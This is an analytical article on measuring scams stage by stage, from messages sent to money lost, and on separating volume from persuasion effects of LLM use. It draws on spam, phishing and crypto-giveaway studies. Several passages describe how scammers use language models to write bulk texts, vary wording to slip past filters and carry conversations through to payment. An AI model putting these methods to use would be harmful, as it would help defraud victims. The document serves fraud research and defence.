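# Measuring scams stage by stage: would AI show up as more messages or as more persuasive ones?

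## The stages from sent message to money lost

A scam is a fraud in which one person deceives or manipulates another into handing over money, or information the scammer can turn into money. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) similarly describes scams as a way of committing fraud by deception or manipulation. Many begin with a message from a stranger by email, text or social media. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints about online crime from the public, lists 2025 losses of $8.6 billion to investment scams, $3 billion to business email compromise (fraud against the people who make a company's payments) and $929 million to romance scams.

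Scammers can now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, to write the first message or hold the conversation that follows. LLMs could raise losses by letting scammers contact more people or by making each contact more convincing. Either would increase the yearly total of money lost, so telling them apart requires counts at each step between the first message and the payment.

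### The scam funnel

A scam funnel is the sequence of stages from messages sent to money lost. The stage rate is the share of one stage that continues to the next. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, a 2008 academic project, counted these stages for real spam, from the emails that a network of hijacked computers tried to send to the purchases that recipients tried to make. The table defines the stages of an ordinary email scam and illustrates them with invented numbers.

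| Stage | Rate that leads to it | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | none | none | 1,000,000 messages |
| Passed the filter | Pass rate: share of sent messages that get past blocking and filtering to a place where the recipient can see them | 20% | 200,000 messages |
| Opened | Open rate: share of delivered messages that recipients open | 30% | 60,000 messages |
| Clicked or answered | Response rate: here, share of opened messages that recipients answer | 1% | 600 replies |
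| Paid | Payment rate: share of people who responded and then lost money | 5% | 30 victims |
| Amount lost | Loss per victim: money lost divided by people who lost any | $1,000 (mean) | $30,000 |

Multiplying down the table gives the total:

total loss = messages sent × pass rate × open rate × response rate × payment rate × loss per victim

With the invented numbers, that is 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $30,000.

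The equation holds for every campaign, however people behave, because it is true by arithmetic. Write N for messages sent, D for delivered, O for opened, R for responses, V for victims and L for the total loss. The right-hand side is then N × (D/N) × (O/D) × (R/O) × (V/R) × (L/V), which simplifies to L. We need data to find out how large each rate is and whether the other rates stay the same when one of them changes. If they do, doubling any single factor doubles the loss. A scammer who went from $30,000 to $60,000 might have sent two million messages instead of one million (a volume effect), or might have sent the same million and got answers from 2% of readers instead of 1% (a persuasion effect).

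Senders and researchers often cannot see whether a recipient opened a message. The formula then omits the open rate, and the response rate becomes the share of delivered messages that get a response, which is what the term normally means. In the example it would be 0.3%. It also matters whether a response is a click or a reply, because a person can click a link out of curiosity and close the page, while a reply starts a conversation.

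The last factor has to be the mean loss per victim. If 29 of the 30 victims lost $100 and one lost $27,100, the total would still be $30,000 and the mean $1,000, but the median would be $100. Real losses can be lopsided too. Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024), in *Give and Take*, traced payments to fake cryptocurrency giveaways advertised on Twitter, where the scammer promises to double whatever the victim sends. They found that 24 of the 671 payments brought in half the money.

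Researchers often leave out the middle stages and publish only a conversion rate, the number of victims divided by the count at some earlier stage. In the example, the same 30 victims give a conversion rate of 0.003% of messages sent, 0.015% of messages delivered or 5% of people who replied, so a conversion rate means little until the reader knows which earlier count it uses.

### Messages, people, conversations and campaigns

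The example switches from counting messages to counting people partway through. This doesn't affect the rates, because the invented scammer writes to each person once, but real senders often write to the same person repeatedly. If the million messages went to 100,000 people, ten each, the 30 victims would still be 0.003% of messages but would be 0.03% of people, a tenfold difference that comes only from the choice of unit. Someone who replies to two of the ten messages also adds two replies but at most one victim, so dividing by replies, when the definition calls for people, lowers the payment rate.

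Liu and colleagues found that 0.12% of giveaway scam tweets produced a victim, compared with 0.0039% of views of scam livestreams on YouTube. They caution against comparing the figures directly, even though the first is about thirty times the second, because one tweet can have any number of readers and the data didn't include how many. The mean loss also depends on the unit, because the 671 payments came from 528 senders. It was about $4,000 per payment and about $5,100 per sender.

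The word "victim" can refer to people at different stages. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied fake login pages with the help of a large financial services company and called everyone who visited such a page a victim, 4.8 million of them in a year. At least 7.42% of visitors went on to give up their credentials and suffer a fraudulent transaction. The other visitors had clicked but may have lost nothing.

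Some studies count conversations rather than messages. *PreScam* (2026), which tests how well software can predict where a scam is heading, defines a scam conversation as a multi-turn dialogue between scammer and victim, with phases of initial contact, engagement and termination. Such a count excludes unanswered messages, so a success rate per conversation covers only the later stages of a scam and will look far higher than a rate per message.

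The term "campaign" is even looser. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts each distinct email subject line as a campaign and each phishing website as an "attack", even if scammers advertise the site through thousands of different links. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 425,808 attacks and 45,156 campaigns for June 2026. From April to June, attacks rose by 31% and campaigns more than doubled, but neither figure is a number of messages. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) defines a campaign as a set of victims' reports linked by a shared internet address, domain, email address or phone number. A scammer who changes the subject line therefore starts a new campaign by APWG's definition but not by this one.

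Official crime surveys have a similar problem. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, publishes both incidents (the number of crimes) and prevalence (the share of people who were victims). A person defrauded twice is counted twice in incidents but only once in prevalence.

### How the chain differs between scams

Phishing for passwords departs furthest from the table, because the victim never pays anyone. The attacker copies a real site and sends out links to it. Some recipients visit, and some of those enter their credentials, which the attacker then uses to get into the account and move money. The table's payment rate is therefore the product of the share of visitors who enter their credentials and the share of those whose accounts the attacker exploits. The 7.42% that Oest and colleagues measured covers both. The security firm Fortra, a contributor to the APWG report, noted an increase in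 "two-step phishing", where the first email is an innocent-looking business inquiry and the link arrives only after the recipient replies. This adds a reply rate before the click rate, and the first email contains no link for a filter to inspect.

A one-off fake bill has the shortest chain. The message is itself the demand for money, and a recipient who believes it can pay without replying, so the sensible measure is the share of delivered bills that people pay. Existing figures tend to use another unit. The ONS cites a 2024 Home Office survey in which 11% of businesses with employees had experienced fake invoice fraud in the previous year. That is a share of businesses, and it doesn't show how many fake invoices scammers sent.

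Small marketplace scams follow slightly different stages. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) describes the "free item, just pay delivery" version, in which the scammer lists furniture for free, a buyer writes in, and the scammer asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Because the buyer makes the first contact, the first stage to count is the number of people who see the listing.

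Long romance and investment scams add weeks of conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors who had worked as low-level scammers in Southeast Asian compounds. They divide the scam into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating profiles, and ask early on about their job, family and investment experience. In the Line, they build trust through daily messages over weeks or months. In the Sinker, a senior operator steers the victim to a fake investment platform, shows early gains, often allows a real withdrawal or two, and presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the operator invents fees and account freezes to collect more.

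Scam workers drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to answer, so some people who reply never pay because the worker has dropped them. A low payment rate could therefore mean that targets resisted or that scammers were selective. The loss per victim is the sum of many payments and frequently reaches tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. It depends on how long the victim stays involved as well as on the size of each deposit.

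In business email compromise, the scammer poses as an executive, colleague or supplier and asks an employee to send money or change payment details. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) notes that the scammer often does this from a real account taken over by deception or hacking. A successful password phish at one company then supplies the sending address for a fraud on the next, and a message from a supplier's real account is more likely to get past the filter and to persuade the reader. Other scammers only imitate a real exchange. Fortra describes a group it calls Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching beneath a forged email thread between the coaching firm and a company executive. The money goes to money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their bank accounts and pass them on.

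This fraud has far fewer victims than mass scams, but the sums are large. IC3's figures for October 2013 to December 2023 work out to about $127,000 of "exposed" loss for each US victim who complained. Fortra's figure of $61,732 for the second quarter of 2026 is instead the average amount that scammers *requested* in attempts at wire fraud. It measures an early stage, since it includes requests that employees ignored. Only 17% of the attempts Fortra saw were for wire transfers, and more than half were for gift cards.

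Some scams end without any payment. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* examined 500 reports of employment scams, and the outcomes it recorded include the disclosure of sensitive information such as social security numbers and bank accounts. Any later losses from that disclosure will be counted in a different funnel, if at all.

### After the loss

The stage after payment is reporting, and most victims do not report the fraud. In testimony to Congress in 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited a finding that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, the 30 victims in the invented example would file one or two complaints. The complaint database would contain almost no record of the million messages sent or the 60,000 opened.

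Complaint data therefore cover only some of the cases that reach the last stages, and those cases may not be representative. If people who lose a great deal complain more readily than people who lose $50, the average loss among complaints will exceed the true average loss per victim. A few people also complain about scams that cost them nothing, so the share of reports with a loss depends on how many of them report and does not measure the payment rate. The ONS calls recorded fraud a poor indicator of volume or trends, largely because so many victims never report.

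### What an LLM can do at each stage

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) uses a simpler version of the chain, based on accounts the company has banned: the ping (cold outreach), the zing (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and the sting (taking money or information). Scammers had used the company's models at all three stages. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) also lists planning and reconnaissance among the stages where an LLM can help. Both happen before any message is sent, and the funnel has no count for either.

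At the sending stage, one network, probably in Cambodia, had the model write text messages to send in bulk to US phone numbers. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described early trials in which a model worded the greeting differently for each target, which would make it harder for filters to block copies of a known text. Another group, probably in Nigeria, asked how to avoid social media platforms' restrictions on advertisements.

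To get replies and keep the conversation going, scammers use models to polish their tone, write life stories for invented investment experts and draft the next answer from the chat so far. The Cambodian network filled a WhatsApp group with a scripted conversation among half a dozen fake investors for anyone who joined to see. Closer to the payment, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that generated forged legal notices and a fake trading screen, and told victims to pay activation fees and fictitious fines.

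A newer question is whether a model can carry the whole conversation through to payment. Squire had ten models play the seller in the delivery-fee scam, and 737 of 1,200 chats (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. The buyers were also models, so the 61% doesn't estimate how often people would pay. The cost is more informative, because human labour has traditionally limited how many targets a scammer could talk to. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' interviews, which ended in 2025, still considered trafficked workers cheaper than model access, and their bosses had experienced staff handle the final step of getting the money.

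Most of the scammers' AI use that OpenAI saw in 2025 was for simple tasks such as translation. Translation makes it hard to separate the effect of more messages from that of more persuasive ones. A scammer who gains fluent Portuguese can write to people who were previously out of reach, and will also sound more plausible to the Portuguese speakers already on the list.

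## Scams measured from first contact to payment

Counting every stage of a scam would require data from the scammer, the mail or phone company, the recipient and the bank, and no single organisation holds all of it. Researchers have still observed much of the path from first contact to payment for a few real campaigns, each time through unusual access: a network of hijacked computers, a public record of cryptocurrency payments, a company's web logs, or a leak from a phishing kit.

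### Counting from the sender's side

CCIED's *Spamalytics*, by Chris Kanich and colleagues, still has the fullest counts, which date from spring 2008. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one owner's control) that sent spam. Master servers issued the orders, "worker" computers sent the emails, and "proxy" computers passed orders and reports between them. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as proxies, and 75,869 workers connected to them. Whenever a spam order passed through, the researchers' software replaced the link in the email with one to their own copy of the advertised site. The spammers still chose the wording, the addresses and the timing.

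One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, called Postcard and April Fool, told recipients to download a program to see an electronic card or a joke. In the real campaigns that program was the Storm malware, but the researchers replaced it with a harmless one that signalled to their server when someone ran it.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in the sending orders | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
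| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Reached an inbox | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Site visits | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Last count as a share of emails sent | 0.0000081% | 0.000378% | 0.000561% |

(The paper also gives a lower total for April Fool, 38.7 million.)

The researchers estimated the second row from the workers' delivery reports, which listed whether the mail server had accepted each message. Workers often went offline or switched proxies partway through a job, so some reports never arrived and others covered orders the researchers hadn't seen. The researchers therefore multiplied the number of emails ordered by the success rate in the reports they had, which was about 24% for the pharmacy emails.

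A mail server can accept a message and still put it in the spam folder, so the acceptance rate can overstate how many messages reach the inbox. The researchers added their own test accounts to the workers' address lists and checked which folder the spam landed in. Of the pharmacy emails sent to their Gmail accounts, 0.00683% reached the inbox. The share was 0.00173% at Yahoo, zero at Hotmail and 0.131% behind Barracuda's commercial filter. The three free providers accounted for about a sixth of Storm's targets, and the researchers didn't know what filters the other recipients had, so they left the inbox row blank.

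The missing count of delivered emails makes a large difference to the response rate. If every recipient had had Gmail's filter, about 24,000 pharmacy emails would have reached inboxes, and the 10,522 visits would imply a 44% click rate. At the Barracuda rate, about 455,000 would have reached inboxes, and the click rate would be 2.3%. A 44% click rate for Viagra spam is hard to believe. More likely, most visitors used mail systems with weak filters, and some may have clicked from the spam folder. The study therefore gives a good count of visits per email sent but no usable response rate.

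In the paper's comparison of countries, recipients in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria visited the sites at the highest rates, and recipients in the United States at the lowest. The ratio of pharmacy to malware visits was similar for most countries, which the researchers read as a sign that filtering and general caution mattered more than interest in the product. Here too, they couldn't separate the effect of filtering from that of caution.

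The counts after the click are much more reliable. Only 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy something, while 8.3% of visitors in each malware campaign ran the program. Per email sent, Postcard succeeded about 47 times as often as the pharmacy campaign. Its visit rate was only 1.5 times as high, but its visitors were 31 times as likely to run the program as pharmacy visitors were to try to buy. Nearly all of the difference therefore arose after the click, and a comparison of clicks alone would have missed it. Downloading a free program is a much smaller commitment than making a purchase.

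The click counts also had to be corrected, because security companies run software that opens links in spam to inspect them. The researchers attributed 87% of the page requests on the pharmacy site to this software and removed them using a set of rules, such as excluding any address that opened links from several different emails.

No one paid, because the site returned an error when a visitor pressed "Checkout", but the researchers assumed that each attempt would have become a sale. The 28 shopping carts came to $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. The researchers estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day, since their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm. At the going price for hired spam of a little under $80 per million emails, sending the emails that led to those 28 carts would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers therefore inferred that Storm's owners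 were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves.

The researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. The data are old, and with only 28 purchases, chance alone could easily move the pharmacy rate by a third in either direction. The illicit shop may also have sent the buyers their pills, so they were not necessarily victims of fraud.

### Counting back from the payments

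Researchers can measure the payment stage of cryptocurrency scams because anyone can look up the payments to a given address. Liu and colleagues used these payment records to study giveaway scams on Twitter and YouTube. For Twitter, they took 3,863 scam domains that other researchers had collected in the first half of 2022 and searched Google's copy of public tweets for links to them. They found 457,248 tweets promoting 361 of the domains. For YouTube, from July 2023 to January 2024, they ran software that searched for cryptocurrency livestreams, checked short recordings for QR codes, read the links in the chat and opened the sites. It found 2,069 scam streams.

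Liu and colleagues matched payments to lures by time, because a payment to a scammer's address doesn't show what led the payer to it. They counted a Twitter payment only if it arrived within a week of a tweet promoting the site, and a YouTube payment only if it arrived during a stream or up to eight hours after it ended. They also dropped payments from known scam addresses, since scammers move money between their own wallets.

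| | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| All incoming payments | 1,633 | 2,074 |
| Payments matched to a lure | 671 | 638 |
| Value of all payments | $6.6 million | $4.7 million |
| Value of matched payments | $2.7 million | $1.9 million |
| Different senders among matched payments | 528 | 399 |
| Conversion rate | 0.12% of tweets | 0.0039% of views |

The matching can err in both directions. Some unmatched payments must have come from victims who found the site by another route, since 91% of the known scam domains never appeared in the Twitter data. Some matched payments may also have come from such victims and fallen within the window by chance. Counting every payment would multiply the revenue on each platform by about 2.4, and Liu and colleagues think the true figure for Twitter lies between the two totals.

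The two conversion rates can't be compared without the number of views per tweet. The rates per view would be the same if the average tweet had 31 views, but Twitter's would be about a tenth of YouTube's if it had 300. The data also come from periods more than a year apart, and the scammers had changed the currency they used as bait. Ripple was mentioned in 91% of the tweets, and Bitcoin in 65% of the streams. So we can't tell from these figures on which platform the scam was more convincing.

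Liu and colleagues compare their rates, with caveats, to the pharmacy spam of 2008, and argue that differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. That argument seems too strong, because a livestream view has already passed any filter and reached a person, while most of the pharmacy emails never reached a mailbox. Dividing the 28 purchases by emails accepted, instead of emails sent, shrinks the gap with YouTube from about 480-fold to about 115-fold. Dividing them by the inbox count that the Barracuda rate implies would close the gap, although that filter was probably stricter than most.

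The payments were very uneven. On Twitter, 24 payments made up half of the revenue and averaged about $56,000, while the other 647 averaged about $2,100. On YouTube, 20 payments made up half of the revenue. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how well a scam works, because a few rich victims can double a campaign's takings while the number of victims stays the same. In the funnel equation, this would appear as a higher mean loss per victim, and so as a persuasion effect, even if the message were unchanged and the scammer had been lucky.

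Liu and colleagues had no count of visits to the scam sites, so they couldn't tell whether viewers ignored the link or opened the site and then decided against paying.

More recent work on payments covers even less of the chain. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) checked 2,539 cryptocurrency addresses found in phishing emails and found that only 215 (8.5%) had ever received money, $414,979 in total. Among the Bitcoin addresses that had received money, those that appeared in more emails did not collect more (a rank correlation of 0.02), although wide distribution did raise an address's chance of receiving anything. This gives a hint about the effect of volume, but the number of times an address appears in a research collection is not a count of emails sent. *Anansi* (2026) traced payments in job scams that begin with a message and found a median income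 of $3,240 per Bitcoin wallet. One wallet can hold money from several victims, so this is not the loss per victim.

### Counting from the click onward

Phishing for passwords or card numbers leaves no public record of payments, but the real company can detect some visits to the fake page. Oest and colleagues noticed that phishing pages often load logos and scripts from the real company's servers, or send the victim to the real site afterwards, and that both leave traces in the company's web logs. Working with a large financial services company, they matched its logs from October 2018 to September 2019 against lists of known phishing sites. If a visitor's browser carried an identifier from an earlier visit to the real site, the company could link the visit to an account and check whether fraud followed.

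The paper's figure of 4.8 million victims is a count of web events from identifiable customers, according to its own breakdown of the data. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people may be closer to two million. The company did not allow the exact number to be published.

The share of these customers who later had a fraudulent transaction, 7.42%, does count people. The fraud came an average of five days after the visit. The researchers call 7.42% a lower bound on the success of phishing, because they couldn't identify fraud against visitors the company couldn't trace to an account, or see what scammers did with stolen information outside this company. A few of the customers might have suffered fraud even without the phishing page, which would inflate the figure.

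Oest and colleagues also had no count of emails sent. They had 68,502 reports of phishing emails that customers had forwarded in a single month, which showed when scammers sent the emails. Their method detected only pages that contacted the company's servers, about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the company. Their agreement with the company kept them from publishing the amount of money lost.

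Their data show that the number of phishing sites is a poor measure of how many people visit them. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the identifiable visits. In the last three months of the study, visits rose far more steeply than the number of phishing addresses. The APWG's count of phishing websites has the same problem, because a page that nobody opens adds as much to the count as a page that draws 100,000 visitors.

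The big attacks owed much of their success to staying online. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and security services detected it about nine hours in. Within two hours of detection, browser warnings had cut its relative effectiveness by more than half. But the campaign with the most visits, on a single hacked domain, ran for 259 days. The operators of this and other large campaigns hid their pages from security software, in some cases by showing each visitor a different address. Five of the twenty largest campaigns also translated their pages automatically to suit the visitor's location, and one kit offered 14 languages. Scammers therefore got some of the benefit of machine translation before they had LLMs.

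Text-message phishing has a larger dataset, from a kit called Magic Cat. Its developer, known as Darcula, rents it to other scammers, who send texts about a held parcel or an unpaid toll. The texts link to a fake page that asks for a card number to pay a small fee. Researchers at the Norwegian security company Mnemonic began investigating after such texts spread through Norway in December 2023. They found that the page sent everything a visitor typed, character by character, to a channel the scammers shared. The researchers joined the channel and watched victims' names and card numbers arrive live.

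After a tip from a Mnemonic employee, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK obtained a copy of the kit and a dataset covering seven months. NRK journalists Gundersen, Husebye and colleagues (2026) counted 13.1 million rows, which they took to be one person each, and 959,000 card numbers. They tested the numbers with the Luhn algorithm, which checks a card's last digit against the digits before it. About 32,000 numbers failed this test or had the wrong length. Another 43,000 lacked a valid security code, which left 884,000 cards. A made-up number passes the Luhn test one time in ten, so with only 32,000 failures, probably no more than a few thousand made-up numbers passed.

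By these counts, 6.7% of people who followed a link gave up usable card details. This is close to the 7.42% in the login-page study, but it includes everyone who handed over such details, whether or not anyone later used them.

heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* reports 13 million clicks, which may represent fewer people, because someone who opened links in two texts could well have been recorded twice. However, Magic Cat's pages loaded only on phones using a mobile network. The scammers set this restriction to keep security researchers out, but it should also have kept out much of the automated traffic that inflated the raw counts in the Storm study.

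The scammers also wanted the code a bank sends when someone adds a card to a phone's digital wallet. With it, they could put the victim's card on their own phone and spend without a PIN. NRK counted about 19,000 Norwegian cards in the data, and over 2,000 of their owners had also given up the code. interest.co.nz's *Prolific 'Darcula' messaging scammers who have hit thousands of Kiwis* reports that over 59,000 people in New Zealand clicked, 10,755 gave a valid card and 1,410 of those also gave a code. New Zealanders who clicked were nearly three times as likely to hand over a card as people in the dataset as a whole (18% against 6.7%), even though the scammers were using the same kit. The brands they imitated and the phone companies' filtering may both have differed, and the published counts don't show how much each contributed.

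Data on the payment stage are fragmentary. One Norwegian bank, SpareBank 1 SMN, checked its customers' cards against the list and found suspicious transactions on a large number of them. One card was charged 12 times in ten minutes, and its owner lost 50,000 kroner. NRK does not report the total loss or the share of cards the scammers used.

The journalists also phoned 259 people on the list and spoke to 140. Many denied that anyone had tricked them, although the list contained their correct names, addresses and card details. Some may not have known they had been scammed. A survey that asked people whether they had been scammed would presumably have missed those who denied it.

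Nobody knows how many texts the scammers sent. Some boasted in a chat group of sending tens of thousands a day, according to heise online. If each of the roughly 600 operators had sent 10,000 a day for seven months, the total would be about 1.3 billion texts and the click rate about 1%. At 50,000 a day, the click rate would be 0.2%. The boasts are too unreliable to show which rate is closer to the truth.

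### Which stages each study saw

| Stage | Storm pharmacy spam (CCIED) | Giveaway scams (Liu and colleagues) | Fake login pages (Oest and colleagues) | Magic Cat (Gundersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 347.6 million emails | 457,248 tweets; 2,069 streams | Not seen | Not seen |
| Passed the filter | Mail-server acceptance and test accounts only | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
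| Opened or viewed | Not seen | YouTube only, roughly 10 million views | Not seen | Not seen |
| Clicked | 10,522 visits | Not seen | 4.8 million web events | 13.1 million rows |
| Gave details or tried to pay | 28 purchase attempts | Not seen | Not counted separately | 884,000 cards |
| Lost money | None, by design | 528 senders (Twitter); 399 (YouTube) | 7.42% of identifiable visitors | One bank's partial check |
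| Amount lost | None; carts worth $2,731.88 | $2.7 million (Twitter); $1.9 million (YouTube) | Not disclosed | No total |

Every column has gaps, and filling them with figures from another column would be a mistake. In the Storm campaigns alone, the rate at which people acted after clicking varied 31-fold between emails that the same botnet sent in the same few weeks.

### AI-assisted campaigns

None of these studies compares AI-assisted campaigns with others. The Storm and login-page data are older than today's chatbots, and Liu and colleagues did not sort the giveaways by how scammers had written them. The Magic Cat data come closest to such a comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* mentions earlier reports that the kit had gained generative AI features for customising messages, but the published counts don't separate messages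 written with those features from the rest.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to follow AI-assisted and ordinary scam campaigns side by side from sending to payment. The closest comparison covers only clicks. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, repeats industry figures of "up to 54%" click-through for AI-enabled operations and roughly 12% for traditional ones. These figures compare a maximum with a typical value. Even if the gap were real, losses would be 4.5 times as high only if the extra people who clicked lost money at the same rate as those who click in traditional campaigns.

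Recent academic work mostly tests messages on volunteers. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), each participant judged LLM-written phishing emails with four increasing levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. The participants knew the emails were simulated, and a "click" meant choosing the open-link option in a survey. The researchers say they did not aim to estimate how often such emails would succeed in practice.

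## What more messages and better messages would each change

Anyone comparing AI-assisted scams with ordinary ones needs to know in advance which counts and rates would change if scammers sent more messages, and which would change if they wrote better ones.

### The two effects

The volume effect is the change in losses from sending more messages or contacting more people while every stage rate stays the same. In the funnel equation, only the number of messages sent grows.

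The persuasion effect is the change in losses that occurs because recipients are more likely to respond or pay, or pay more, when they see a message. The recipients and the number of messages are held fixed, so the effect is how much more the same people would lose if they saw the new message instead of the old one. A better subject line would raise the open rate, a better first message would raise the response rate, and a better story later on would raise the payment rate or the loss per victim.

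The table shows two versions of the invented $30,000 campaign, one with three times as many messages and one with three times the response rate (here, the share of opened messages that recipients answer).

| | Baseline | Three times the messages | Three times the response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passed the filter (20%) | 200,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
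| Opened (30%) | 60,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Response rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Answered | 600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Paid (5%) | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Total loss at $1,000 each | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Both changes produce 90 victims and $90,000 in losses, with the same number of replies, payment rate and loss per victim. A bank or a police force, which learns of a scam only after the payment, would therefore record identical figures in both cases, and so would someone who hacked the scammer's inbox and counted the replies. The cases differ only before the reply, in the number of messages sent, delivered and opened. Many mixtures of the two changes would also give the same total, such as 1.5 times the messages with twice the response rate.

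### Filters, targets and conversations

Three other changes can raise losses, and people often count them as volume or persuasion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a similar division, attributing the success of AI-assisted phishing to realistic content, better targeting and automated infrastructure, and considering the number of attacks separately.

If the pass rate in the example rose from 20% to 60% because more messages got past filters, 600,000 messages would reach inboxes instead of 200,000, and 90 recipients would pay. To recipients, it would look as if the scammer had sent three times as many messages, although the number sent was the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) argue that emails reworded by an LLM make filters that search for known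 scam text obsolete. But filters also check the sender. The researchers budget about one cent per email for new internet domains because filters block domains that send too much, and rewording the text doesn't remove that cost.

Better targeting changes who receives the message. Suppose that 6,000 of the 60,000 readers in the example belong to a group that answers such emails 5.5% of the time, and that the other 54,000 answer 0.5% of the time. The two groups send 330 and 270 replies, which gives the baseline rate of 1%. Now the scammer buys a better address list, and half of the 60,000 readers come from the group that answers more often. The groups then send 1,650 and 150 replies, and the overall response rate rises to 3%, even though the email is the same and each group answers it at the same rate as before.

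*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models this choice of targets. Attacks yield money only from "viable" people, and the attacker can only estimate who they are. In one example, 10% of the population is viable and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. An attacker who goes after everyone succeeds 10% of the time and breaks even. An attacker who ranks people by a fairly accurate score, and stops at the most profitable point, goes after about a quarter of the population and succeeds a third of the time. The success rate more than triples, but the number of victims falls by 18% because the attacker skips viable people with low scores.

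Herley argues that an absurd story about West African riches puts off almost everyone except the people most likely to pay, which spares the scammer many fruitless conversations. A more believable first email could therefore raise the response rate but lower the share of respondents who pay, so a higher response rate alone doesn't show that losses rose.

Automating the conversation changes what happens after a reply. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue that experiments on whether LLM-written emails get more clicks miss the main risk, because scammers already had enough replies but lacked the labour to turn them into payments. A chatbot could supply that labour without sending more first messages or making them more attractive.

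The next table gives the predicted direction of each count and rate when one change happens and everything else stays fixed.

| | More messages | More persuasive messages | Better filter evasion | Better choice of targets | Automated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Up | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Pass rate | Same | Same | Up | Same | Same |
| Messages delivered | Up | Same | Up | Same | Same |
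| Open rate | Same | Up or same | Same | Up or same | Same |
| Response rate | Same | Up or same | Same | Up or same | Same |
| Number of replies | Up | Up or same | Up | Up or same | Same |
| Payment rate | Same | Up or same | Same | Up or same | Up |
| Number of victims | Up | Up or same | Up | Up or same | Up |
| Loss per victim (mean) | Same | Up or same | Same | Up or same | Same |
| Total loss | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up |

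"Up or same" means the change could act at that stage or at another one. The columns for persuasion and targeting are identical, so even complete funnel counts couldn't distinguish them. To do that, a researcher needs to know who the recipients were or send each version of a message to a random half of the same list. Filter evasion differs from higher volume only in the number sent and the pass rate, which recipients can't observe. Automated conversation looks the same as a persuasion effect that changes only the payment rate.

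In practice, sending more messages could also change the rates at later stages, for instance because the new recipients are less promising than the old ones.

### Splitting growth in losses into parts

When several factors change at once, their percentage increases don't add up to the increase in the total. If messages rise by 50% and the response rate by 100%, losses rise by 200%, because 1.5 × 2 = 3. From a baseline of $30,000, that is an increase of $60,000. The extra messages alone would add $15,000 and the higher response rate alone $30,000. The remaining $15,000 arises only because both changed.

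Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. Writing "growth" for the value after the change divided by the value before it, the funnel equation becomes:

log(growth in total loss) = log(growth in messages sent) + log(growth in pass rate) + log(growth in open rate) + log(growth in response rate) + log(growth in payment rate) + log(growth in mean loss per victim)

A factor that stays the same has a growth of 1 and contributes zero. In natural logarithms, the example becomes 1.10 = 0.41 + 0.69. The extra messages account for 37% of the growth and the higher response rate for 63%, or about $22,000 and $38,000 of the additional $60,000. Splitting the shared $15,000 this way is a convention of using logarithms. It is consistent and accounts for the whole increase, but it doesn't show what caused either factor to grow.

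Climate and energy researchers routinely do this. *Forecasting emissions through Kaya identity using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) uses the Kaya identity, which expresses carbon emissions as population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) breaks down changes in energy use across the 50 US states. It calculates the logarithmic change in each factor for each state, then combines the states with weights that reflect their share of energy use at the start and end of the period. Scam researchers could treat types of scam as that paper treats states. Otherwise a shift from parcel texts to romance scams would appear as a jump in the average loss per victim, even if the loss per victim within each type had not changed.

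*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the logarithmic method to cyberattacks. Its factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. "Volume uplift" is the growth in total attempts, and "efficacy uplift" is the growth in the probability of success. Efficacy uplift covers more than persuasion, because an attack also succeeds more often if it gets past antivirus software or hits an easier target.

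### The data needed

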